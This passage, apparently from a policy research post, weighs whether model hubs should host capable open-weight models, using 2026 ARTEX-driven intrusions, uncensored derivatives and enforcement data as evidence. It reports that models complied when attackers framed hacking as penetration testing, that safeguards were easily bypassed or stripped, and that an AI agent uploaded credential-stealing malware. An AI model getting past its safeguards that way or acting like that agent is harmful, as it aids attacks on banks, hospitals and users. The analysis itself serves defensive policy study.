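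Attackers exploited these flaws. Amazon detected attempts from 17 October, four days before the public disclosure, according to *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem*, a post on the security blog Between The Hacks. On 21 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had seen no exploitation. By 26 October it had added them to its list of flaws under attack, and it gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix them. One attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over 24 firewalls and a management server. Three of those systems belonged to an environment affiliated with the US government.

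Only some of the other events in the same headlines involved known attacks. CISA confirmed attacks on a flaw in Brotli, a widely used component that decompresses data. But when Broadcom published a critical advisory for its VMware products, it knew of no attacks on the flaws listed. Between The Hacks warns against treating every website that uses PHP as vulnerable, because many had patches, other protections or a configuration that the attack couldn't exploit.

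The immediate effects included emergency patching, government warnings and temporary website outages, according to International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* (2026). The largest loss may have been at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which disclosed unauthorised withdrawals late in the month. Lambert links to a TechCrunch report that hackers were suspected of stealing billions. That could approach NotPetya's financial damage, but he considers cryptocurrency a poor guide to whether new flaws are causing new harm, since the industry has a long history of thefts. Without evidence of which tools the thieves used, the theft can't support a case for or against open weights.

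A rise in vulnerability disclosures cannot show that serious harm followed. When researchers find an old flaw and the software's maker fixes it, attackers eventually lose a way in. The number of disclosures also depends heavily on how hard defenders search, and in 2026 they had much better models to search with.

### What Lambert changed his mind about

By 25 October, Lambert was publicly asking whether he had been wrong, in a podcast with Florian Brand titled *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. In his post five days later, he still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it".

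So far, he saw technology companies having to work much harder, but not public infrastructure failing. He argued that a working exploit doesn't do harm by itself. An attacker using one against Firefox, for example, also has to get people to visit a malicious website. He thought people were good at muddling through and fixing immediate problems.

He wrote that he should have defined "fine" and given more credit to AI safety researchers who had soberly predicted a new period of instability. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He still considered "fine" a suitable word for people who already expected turbulence, but thought it gave everyone else too mild a picture of what was coming. He also described his view as closer to one in which open models provide balance between attackers and defenders.

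This brings Lambert close to people like Chmura, who predicted more incidents, though he still disagrees with Wiblin. Both Lambert and the modest forecasters would expect a few months of costly patching and more break-ins, so those events can't settle which of them is right about the longer run.

### Attacks with open-weight models

The clearest evidence of attackers using open-weight models comes from ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). A developer called Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026. ARTEX directs whichever AI model the user connects through tasks that range from exploring a target to copying out its data, and includes no model of its own.

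Attackers have used ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework, since at least August against manufacturers, banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others, according to an FBI notice summarised in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026). Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that investigators tied to attackers, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI attributed Flash's popularity to its abilities, its low price and a lack of visible safeguards when the attacker described the work as penetration testing.

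Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October, in which attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings and session histories from the attackers' machines. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that the attackers mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles.

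Some of these break-ins had therefore happened before Lambert wrote on 6 October that little had changed. Blanco, writing the next day, knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. The apparent calm partly reflected how long it takes to investigate an attack.

On 21 October Microsoft blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state for another ARTEX campaign. The group compromised an application from the software company ConnectWise and used it to access the systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several cases the attackers obtained high-level access within three hours of choosing a target.

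The attackers tried common passwords across many accounts, abused applications that customers already trusted, and found bank services that returned another person's record to anyone who supplied the right identifier, a flaw that Vehent says security engineers have been reporting for twenty years. None of this required a zero-day. A hub that refused models able to build end-to-end exploits would have excluded GLM-5.3 but might well have hosted the cheaper DeepSeek model that the attackers used for most of the work. If this pattern continues, a threshold based on advanced exploits will miss a good deal of ordinary crime.

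The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing it in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026). In early November researchers counted over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that later that month the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre used ARTEX to take over an outdated server running GitLab, a system for storing and managing code, in 35 minutes for €2. It also reports attacks on banks, ministries and EU bodies.

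Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) concludes that AI hacking tools such as Artex lower the skill an attacker needs and speed up intrusions. DiMolfetta's *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (2026) reports that Amazon executives were still warning on 1 December that attackers using such tools can move quickly and blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces.

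### Did the attackers need to download anything?

Closed weights would not necessarily have prevented an attack that used an open-weight model. ARTEX connects to outside providers, so its users may have paid DeepSeek for online access to its models. In that case, DeepSeek could have closed their accounts if it had noticed and wanted to. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT models.

In June 2025, Google's threat researchers found that APT28, a Russian hacking group, had built malware that used a Qwen model to generate commands during operations against Ukraine. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's own online service, so the company had a similar opportunity to cut off requests. A ban on downloads would not have affected that attack.

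Google has since seen a China-linked group run open-weight models inside cloud systems the group had already broken into. The models ran on the victim's computers, and no AI company could see the requests or close an account. This kind of case worries gatekeepers because the attackers needed the weights themselves. One confirmed case shows that at least one capable group considered the practice worthwhile, but not how common it is.

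### Why the public record is hard to read

Attackers don't usually disclose which model they used, and victims may not be able to identify it from their logs. In the ARTEX campaigns, the requests came from ordinary programming tools, and many were valid queries to services built to answer them. CrowdStrike could identify the software used in South Korea because the attackers left evidence on their own machines, so more careful attackers may be missing from the record.

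Misuse of closed models is easier to detect, so Lambert's observation that closed models dominate the documented attacks is weaker evidence than it seems about which models attackers use. Microsoft and OpenAI disabled accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups in 2024, and OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks by October 2025. Companies can publish such cases because they can see their customers' requests. Suppose 100 attacks use closed models and 100 use local copies of open-weight ones. If companies report 40 of the first group and investigators identify the model in 5 of the second, closed models will account for 40 of the 45 attacks in which the public knows what model was used.

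Closed models improved during the same months. In April, UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and GLM-5.3 was still months behind the leading models when its weights were released. An increase in attacks after August could therefore come from closed models, open models, or better software like ARTEX that works with both. Nobody has a comparison group of countries where GLM-5.3 was unavailable, which would help separate these causes.

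Defenders' use of open-weight models also makes the overall effect harder to see. If a security team uses GLM-5.3 to fix a vulnerability before anyone attacks it, nothing appears in the public record, whereas a successful attack may appear in an FBI notice. The models could therefore do more good than harm even if most of the visible events are harmful.

Some damage also comes long after the break-in. Spies may keep hidden access to a network for years, and criminals can hold stolen data until they find a use for it. Withers notes that Chinese state hackers establish access to American infrastructure for use in a future crisis. If a model helped them do this in September, any disaster it contributed to might happen much later, or not at all.

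### The patch gap and the balance of attack and defence

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming available and people installing it. It matters more when a model can turn a published fix into an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with six Firefox releases. The figure of $1,000 per release understates the effort behind that result. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the full cost of the Firefox research at more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. The researchers spent about the same amount on Chrome and never broke in.

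To attack the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine the flaw that the published fix addressed with a second, undisclosed one. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, repaired the second flaw on 27 October. But no provider's safeguards stopped the work, and the fastest attack took 12 hours once everything was in place.

Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. If a developer publishes a fix one day after an update, users must wait six days for the next one. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit then has four days to use it, and one who needs 12 hours has five and a half. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fix private until the update is ready, which removes that period, although attackers can still exploit the flaw until users install the update. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

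That question concerns the offence-defence balance, which Withers defines as the relative advantage of attacking over defending, particularly in the resources each side needs to succeed. He thinks AI mostly helped defenders before 2025, but gives three reasons why this could change.

First, running the best models can cost defenders more than attackers. A company with 500 programs exposed to the internet would spend $500,000 to examine them all at $1,000 each, while an attacker can spend $1,000 on one and hope it has a flaw. ARTEX suggests that an attacker can spend far less when the target has neglected its updates. Second, AI could carry out whole attacks at machine speed, and the ConnectWise intrusions came fairly close to that. Third, attackers can tolerate unreliable tools, because a failed attack is a much smaller problem for a criminal than automated defences mistakenly shutting down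 the network are for a company. ARTEX creates a lot of suspicious traffic, but the FBI warns that an attack may be over before defenders can organise a response.

Even so, Withers doesn't think the outcome is fixed. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit without speeding up defence, but that automatic patching might eventually correct this. Many of the weaknesses that ARTEX exploited also have ordinary fixes. For example, a bank can check that each customer is allowed to see the record they request, whatever model the attacker uses.

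On the evidence up to early December, attackers seem to be working faster and at larger scale, and the forecasts of more incidents look right. It is still unclear how much open weights contributed to this, but GLM-5.3 itself seems to have contributed less than cheaper models did.

### What this can teach about biology

A similar wait for evidence would be much less informative in biology. Cyberattacks are common enough that investigators can learn from the smaller ones, but the first successful biological attack could be a disaster. If models cause a pandemic with a probability of about 1 in 300 a year, roughly the rate needed to produce Greenblatt's 100,000 expected deaths, there is a 97% chance that ten years will pass without one. Ten quiet years would therefore hardly distinguish that danger from no danger.

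Software can also be repaired far faster than a vaccine can reach people. CISA could give federal agencies three days to update PHP, and an updated server was then safe from that flaw. Lambert's confidence that people will muddle through depends on repairs after the first failures, so even if he is right about software, his argument doesn't apply to pathogens.

Biological attacks wouldn't spread in the same way either. Someone with ARTEX can try hundreds of servers in a weekend for a few euros each and lose almost nothing when most attempts fail. Someone trying to grow a virus needs materials, equipment and weeks of work for each attempt, and software can't run thousands of those attempts at once. Criminals' quick adoption of ARTEX is therefore poor evidence that amateurs will soon make biological weapons. ARTEX's design is more relevant because it made ordinary models more dangerous by giving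 them tools and a plan. Design software or an automated laboratory might do the same in biology.

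## If a hub refused a model, could misusers still get it?

Anyone determined enough could probably still get a well-known model that a single hub refused. But the refusal could be worthwhile, because some people would give up or settle for a weaker model. How many would do so is a major uncertainty in estimating m, the share of harm that a refusal prevents. No published measurement of this seems to exist for language models. The closest evidence comes from image models. When one hub banned thousands of them, users copied them to other sites, including Hugging Face.

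### Other places to get a model

If a hub refuses a model, the developer can put the files on its own website. People would quickly learn from news reports where to find a new model from Z.ai or Moonshot AI. A small developer would find self-hosting harder, because sending huge files to many people is expensive. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

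The developer could also use another hub, such as ModelScope, which is an obvious choice for a Chinese company and isn't bound by Hugging Face's decisions. But hubs in other countries aren't always more permissive. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models whose makers advertise a use that hubs restrict, mostly sexual images and copyrighted characters. They found 621 on Hugging Face and only 20 on ModelScope, although their keyword search may have missed more on one site than on the other.

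No company can delete every copy of a model that spreads by file sharing. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, the front page of one file-sharing service, advertises more than 669,000 eligible models. But few people seem to be sharing them. None of the eight trending models that listed a number of sharers had more than nine, and one 765-gigabyte model had only one. If that person's connection could send 100 megabits a second, one download would take about 17 hours, which might deter a curious hobbyist, but a criminal group could easily wait that long.

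Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, describes a smaller archive that is open only to members. At the end of November it listed 33 entries, 23 of them models with their refusals removed. Hugging Face still hosted all the source copies without access conditions, so the archive has so far been mainly a backup in case they are removed.

Both services currently accept models only from Hugging Face. A model that Hugging Face refused at upload would therefore not reach either service, but one that it removed a week later might. The operators could change these rules, and Pirate Face already plans to let people publish directly.

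### What happened after earlier removals

Civitai, a hub for image models, tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules, according to Wang and colleagues. The stricter rules had little visible effect on new uploads to Civitai. In April, developers published 451 new models there of the kind the researchers were tracking, and in May they published 446.

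The researchers found that Civitai had removed 997 of the archive's models in the study, or 12%. The share of removed models that survived depends on how many Civitai removed in total. The 997 would be nearly all of them if Civitai had removed 1,000 such models, but about a tenth if it had removed 10,000.

Civitai also banned models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The models were still there more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. After journalists sent Hugging Face the addresses of specific models, it removed some of them but didn't ban the accounts responsible for most of the uploads.

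Hugging Face also stores files for the archive. Wang and colleagues traced files for a quarter of the archive's models to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Closing those accounts could have cut off many copies at once, though some of the models had other sources. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) similarly finds that a few models produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos, and that a small number of platforms distribute most of the variants.

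None of this research compares downloads before and after a removal. A removal can greatly reduce downloads even if anyone who searches can still find a copy. If people downloaded a model 10,000 times a month from one hub, and 4,000 times a month elsewhere after its removal, downloads would have fallen by 60%. To judge the effect on misuse, the hub would also need to know whether misusers were among the people who gave up.

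Large language models may be harder to spread this way. About 95% of the image models in the study were small add-ons that adjust a larger model, so an enthusiast can store thousands of them. A model the size of GLM-5.3 takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so fewer volunteers will keep a copy and fewer people can run it.

### Uncensored derivatives

According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone had removed the models' safeguards. These made up about 0.2% of the hub's models. The count excludes derivatives whose uploaders didn't use these tags, and it probably includes many versions of the same few models.

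In early October, Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other derivatives on the hub, including versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 advertised as having few or no restrictions. Other uploaders still marketed models for offensive hacking, and one group claimed that its GLM-5.3 derivative had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

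Some of the remaining models may comply with Hugging Face's policy, which bans content designed for attacks but does not ban every model without safeguards. Even "offensive security" can describe legitimate penetration testing. But Hugging Face has not explained how it distinguishes the model it removed from others with very similar descriptions. A rule based on capability would avoid some of this difficulty because it would treat equally capable derivatives of GLM-5.3 alike, whatever their uploaders called them.

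Whether hosting ready-made derivatives adds more harm than hosting the originals depends on how well the originals' refusals work. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for crime and are able to run it. If 700 of them can get past the original's refusals by themselves, the ready-made derivative helps only the other 300, so most of the harm comes from hosting the original. If only 100 can, the derivative helps 900, and most of the harm comes from hosting the derivative.

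For hacking, removing GLM-5.3's derivatives while keeping the original would probably achieve little, because the original refused none of Irregular's tasks and simple techniques got past its safeguards most of the time in Anthropic's tests. A derivative of Reflection AI's Beam might add more to what misusers can do in biology, since the original refused about 65% of high-risk requests. As developers improve refusal training, hosting ready-made derivatives will matter more.

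Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different. He is right that a hub can spare thousands of people the work. But once one skilled person has made a derivative, others can copy it, so derivatives refused by one hub can move to other hosts, just as originals can.

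The derivatives also have legitimate users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a summary of the Transformer article. Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, wants to allow customisation without removing every safeguard.

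For many defenders, the original model is enough. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July breach, and *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) advises other companies to have an open model ready on their own machines. Defenders could still do this if a hub restricted only the derivatives. If a hub refused an original for being too capable, it would also have to refuse the full-strength derivatives, since they can do the same things with fewer refusals.

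### How well does Hugging Face enforce the rules it already has?

A rule against capable models would work only if the hub enforced it. Hugging Face has long banned sexual content made without consent. In July 2026 the technology watchdog AI Forensics examined how that ban works in practice. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude.

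The researchers focused on Spaces, the applications that run on Hugging Face's own machines, where the company has the most control. They used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces and found that only 3% checked the images or videos they produced for prohibited content, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers then gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person and one simple instruction to undress that person, and seven did.

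To learn what users wanted, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about 650) sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. About 50 targeted a minor.

The researchers consider the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise the Spaces for sexual use. But it could also be too high, because people may reword and resubmit a request after an error, and those looking for sexual images may be more persistent than those who want to remove a background. The experiment is strong evidence that many people try to use these tools for abuse, but not a reliable estimate of how common such requests are across the hub. Bouchaud told WIRED that the danger is real because people already use the hub in this way.

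Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Clément Delangue two days after WIRED published the findings. In her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she noted that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards. The company had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had tried.

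Hugging Face could require the most popular image-editing Spaces to check their images with freely available software, as a few developers already do. A single filter might well fail across 1.5 million Spaces with different code, but that is a weak reason not to check the ones people use most.

Hugging Face has acted faster against malware, which attacks the person who downloads it. In November 2026 an ARTEX agent uploaded fake models that stole login credentials, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). But its scanners had given no warning about one of them. Researchers can point to the malicious code in such a file, and the victims are the hub's own users. A capability rule would be harder to enforce because staff would have to judge what somebody else might do with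 a working model.

Governments also struggle with enforcement. A European Union ban on nudification systems took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that the ban covers both systems designed for nudification and those without reasonable safeguards against it, so it goes further than Hugging Face's rule against content "designed" for attacks. Mantzarlis reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the first day. That is too early to judge the law, but it shows that a ban alone is not enough to take such sites offline.

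### Options between hosting and refusing

A hub can make misuse harder without refusing a model outright.

| Measure | What it would stop | Cost to legitimate users | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Downloads by anonymous users and people who fear being traced | Less privacy, slower access, and rejection of some independent researchers | Staff approve a convincing liar, or an approved user leaks the files |
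| Delay | Misuse in the first weeks, if other sites also wait | Later access to a useful model | Harmless models wait too, and tests may not finish in time |
| Lower search visibility | Discovery by casual users | Good models become harder to find | People with a direct link are unaffected |
| No hosted running | Use through the hub by people without powerful computers | Small organisations lose a cheap way to try the model | Misusers switch to another online service |
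| Shared lists of removed files | Exact copies on participating hubs | Little, if the lists are accurate | Altered copies get through, and one hub's mistake spreads to the others |
| Capability tests above a cut-off | Dangerous models that are large or popular | Testing delays and some wrongful refusals | Small, new or badly tested models get through |

Identity checks suit models that only a few people need, such as those with unusual skill in virology. For a general programming model, the hub might have to check hundreds of thousands of people. Staff would then have less time for each application, and the model's files would be more likely to leak.

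Lower search visibility would have done little to limit access to the archive's copies on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of the repositories had a missing or empty description, so hardly anyone would have found them by browsing. People reached them through the archive's own index. Lowering search visibility works better for models whose users don't already know what they are looking for.

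Declining to run a model leaves its weights available, but it prevents misuse like that of APT28, whose malware sent requests to a model through Hugging Face's online service. Other companies may still run the model. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the image models they were tracking on two such services. A hub might do better to run the model itself, with monitoring and account bans, than to leave users to a service that has neither.

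Shared lists of removed files seem worthwhile, at least against people who copy files without changing them. Each list contains the files' digital fingerprints, which other hubs compare with new uploads. Wang and colleagues recommend such lists, and based on their data, the lists would probably catch many copies. For example, two Hugging Face repositories contained the same 9,982 files. If Civitai had shared the banned models' fingerprints in 2025, Hugging Face could have recognised exact copies when they were uploaded.

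In a more recent case, a researcher found five repositories containing malware on Hugging Face in November 2026, and one copy was still available from another service, Ollama, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. A shared list could have alerted Ollama. For disputes about capability, though, each hub should decide for itself after a match. Otherwise one hub's refusal would apply everywhere, and a hub owned by Nvidia would help decide whether its rivals could distribute their models anywhere.

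### Testing 3 million models

Scanning an entire hub for simple signs of trouble is possible. The researcher who found the malicious repositories scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face. But looking for suspicious code in a file is much easier than measuring what a model can do.

Suppose a hub has 3 million models, of which 300 are dangerous enough to refuse. An automated capability test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 1% of the others. It finds 285 dangerous models and misses 15, but it also flags about 30,000 others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models are dangerous enough to refuse.

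At one day per flagged model, an expert would need more than a century to check them all. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about 3,000 wrongly flagged models, more than ten for every dangerous one the test found. If the hub refused every flagged model without a check, it would turn away thousands of harmless models to stop 285 dangerous ones.

If the hub tests only models above a certain size or number of downloads, it tests 3,000 models, including 280 of the 300 dangerous ones. The same test, with its 1% false-positive rate, catches 266 dangerous models and wrongly flags about 27 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flags are correct. The hub misses 34 dangerous models instead of 15, but it avoids nearly 30,000 false alarms.

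| | Test everything | Test above a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 3,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Dangerous models found | 285 | 266 |
| Dangerous models missed | 15 | 34 |
| Harmless models flagged | About 30,000 | About 27 |

The cut-off also makes testing affordable. A run on the UK government's simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Ten such runs for each of 3 million models would cost about $1.4 billion, compared with $1.4 million for 3,000 models. Small models would cost less to run, but most would have no chance of completing the attack.

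Accuracy figures from research can overstate how well a classifier would screen a whole hub. When the automated classifier in Wang and colleagues' study labelled an image model as harmful, it was right about 88% of the time, and it found about 94% of the harmful labels that human reviewers had assigned. But the researchers had already used keywords to select likely cases, and the classifier labelled 83% of the models it examined as harmful. Almost everything on a whole hub is harmless, so a much larger share of its flags would be wrong. The classifier also judged models by their descriptions, which give little information about hacking or biological ability.

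A size cut-off would let through many biological design models, as well as small language models trained for one dangerous task. A popularity cut-off would take effect only after people had downloaded the model. Users had downloaded the five malicious repositories 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, although at least two were only days old. A hub could reduce both problems by testing every large model at upload, requiring separate checks for biological design models, and applying a model's test results to its derivatives unless someone had added a dangerous ability.

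### Where export controls could work

Governments could try to use export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology to foreigners, to stop a model from spreading. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still work for open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

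The June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how strong a control can be before a model's weights are published. The US Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A similar requirement could stop an American developer from posting weights on a public site, because people in every country could download them.

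A hub's refusal wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights, and China produces the strongest open-weight models. Nolan reports in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that the day after the June order, Z.ai promised to publish GLM-5.2's weights the following week.

The US government could instead try to control American hubs. If it required a licence for giving foreigners access to a particular model, Hugging Face would face the same problem as Anthropic and would have to verify its users' nationality or remove the model for everyone. People abroad could then turn to ModelScope, and so could Americans unless another law stopped them. The requirement might also face a legal challenge, since US export rules have long exempted most software and technology that is already public.

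Hardware controls would still have some effect after a model is published. Restrictions on advanced chips can make the next model harder to train, and rules could require companies that rent out computers to check who is running the largest models. These measures would affect GLM-5.3 more than a small model that runs on a laptop. They would not stop attackers who use other people's machines, as the China-linked group did when it ran open-weight models inside its victims' cloud systems.

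## What evidence would change each side's mind?

Supporters of neutral hosting and supporters of gatekeeping can both cite evidence from 2026. A few people have said in advance what results would change their minds, but most haven't, so it is hard to tell which new findings could settle the disagreement.

### Conditions people have stated

Greenblatt gives the most specific conditions. He was willing to tolerate open-weight models that help amateurs make biological weapons, even though he expected about 100,000 deaths a year from them. But in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, he writes that open weights will probably be bad once models can significantly speed up AI research, or can replicate and adapt by themselves. He is less sure that the same holds once models significantly speed up research on biological weapons.

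For AI research, Greenblatt suggests a threshold of perhaps 1.5 times faster algorithmic progress. At that rate, developers would make eighteen months' progress in a year at getting the same ability from less computing power. He guessed that Anthropic's threshold was somewhat higher, so a hub that copied it would probably act later than he would want. A closed model is likely to reach Greenblatt's threshold first, which would give hubs a few months' notice if its developer published the finding.

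If researchers basically solved the problem of keeping AI systems under human control, Greenblatt might accept open release of highly capable models, depending on the danger from biological weapons. He would also have less reason to tolerate open release of less capable models, which he accepts largely because they help outside researchers prevent an AI takeover.

Lambert says his opponents have made a "falsifiable prediction" about hacking, that current open-weight models will cause new kinds of harm "by crippling our cyber infrastructure". He and Brand listed "What will change our minds?" among the questions for their October podcast. Lambert came closest to an answer in a post five days later, when he distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. Anyone using this distinction as a test would still have to decide how large an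 outage counts and how to tell whether an open-weight model contributed to it.

Neither Hugging Face's content policy nor Huang's announcement of the purchase gives a capability level at which the hub would refuse to host a model. Hugging Face's 2024 response to the NTIA comes closer, since its reasoning implies that the company should become more willing to restrict models as closed models' safeguards improve.

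Among gatekeepers, CFG would open models in tiers as evidence of their safety accumulates, though people could disagree about how much evidence each tier needs. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the US Military Academy's counter-terrorism research centre (CTC West Point), questions whether anyone should release a model that has dangerous abilities but no robust safeguards. A developer could answer that objection with safeguards that survive retraining.

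Others disagree about how far ahead closed models will be. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) warns that open-weight models undermine most proposed defences against misuse. Its author doesn't support regulating them today but wants people to look for alternatives while there is still time. The post quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast of rapid AI progress. He thought, without much confidence, that by 2028 governments would have closed systems powerful enough to find and stop most terrorists who used an older open-weight model. The post's author doubts that closed models will be far enough ahead, or that governments could set up that much surveillance in time. Kokotajlo would lose his main reason for worrying less about open-weight models if they stay only a few months behind and closed models don't provide this protection.

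### What investigators could learn from the first major attack

In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* with the Belfer Center. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur. It also examines how mistakes by distributors, as well as by developers and governments, could contribute to one. The predictions can't be tested until such an attack happens, so the absence of one counts neither for nor against them.

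After an attack, a hub would need to know whether the attackers downloaded the model, where they got it, and whether another model would have worked just as well for them. If they got it from a private archive that had copied it from the developer's own website, stricter rules at Hugging Face would have made no difference. If closed models had refused to help them and they then found an uncensored derivative through Hugging Face's search, hosting that derivative would be hard to defend.

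Terrorists already use AI, but the known cases are weak evidence about open weights. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that an Al Qaeda-aligned group used ChatGPT, a closed model, to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in its combat and daily operations, but that matters for hosting only if the group relies on models it has downloaded. The New Delhi case slightly supports neutral hosting, because it suggests that a closed model's safeguards didn't keep attackers from getting useful information.

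A single attack may never settle the matter. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning rather than transform terrorism overnight. If he is right, people will have to judge from a slow trend, in which the effect of open weights is much harder to separate from other causes.

### Observations that should change minds

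The table lists results that should move a reasonable person on one side. "Defenders" here means defenders of neutral hosting.

| Observation | Whom it should move | How far | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory trial shows that a current open-weight model, with its refusals removed, greatly helps beginners | Defenders | Far, for that model and stronger ones | The largest published trial used closed models from mid-2025 |
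| The same trial rules out more than a small gain | Gatekeepers | Moderately, since trained biologists or later models might do better | As above |
| Investigators trace a catastrophic attack to a downloaded model that the attackers couldn't easily have replaced | Defenders | Very far | The New Delhi group used a closed model |
| Investigators trace many ordinary break-ins to downloaded models | Defenders | A little, unless the attacks needed those models | Google saw one group run open-weight models on its victims' computers |
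| A long period passes without a serious attack | Gatekeepers | Moderately for cyber after a few years, hardly at all for biology | Just over three months since the release of GLM-5.3's weights |
| Dangerous knowledge stays out of a large model despite determined retraining | Gatekeepers | Far for biology, not at all for cyber | Partial success in models of 6.9 billion parameters |
| Independent testers repeatedly fail to buy dangerous DNA from any supplier | Gatekeepers | Far for amateurs, less for experts | Kimi K3 disguised some sequences from screening software, but nobody placed an order |
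| Total downloads barely fall after a hub removes a model | Gatekeepers | Far on whether one hub should refuse, not on whether developers should publish | Researchers have counted copies of image models, not downloads |
| Total downloads fall sharply after a removal | Defenders | Moderately, since the people who gave up may be harmless | As above |

Greenblatt guessed that filtering virology out of the training data, or making a model robustly forget it, might cut the risk from open-weight models by a factor of two or three. If filtering halved the danger from amateurs and better DNA screening removed 70% of the rest, 15% of the original danger would remain. A gatekeeper who believed those figures could accept a model with nearly seven times as much raw potential for harm as before.

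A decisive laboratory trial would need more participants or easier tasks than the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. With about 80 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40% at the usual standard of statistical significance. But in the Cambridge trial, fewer than 7% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. If the success rate without AI is 5%, having the same chance of detecting a doubling to 10% takes about 435 people in each group. Researchers could need fewer participants if they gave people more time or recruited former biology students, who are more likely to finish and may also be more likely to be attackers.

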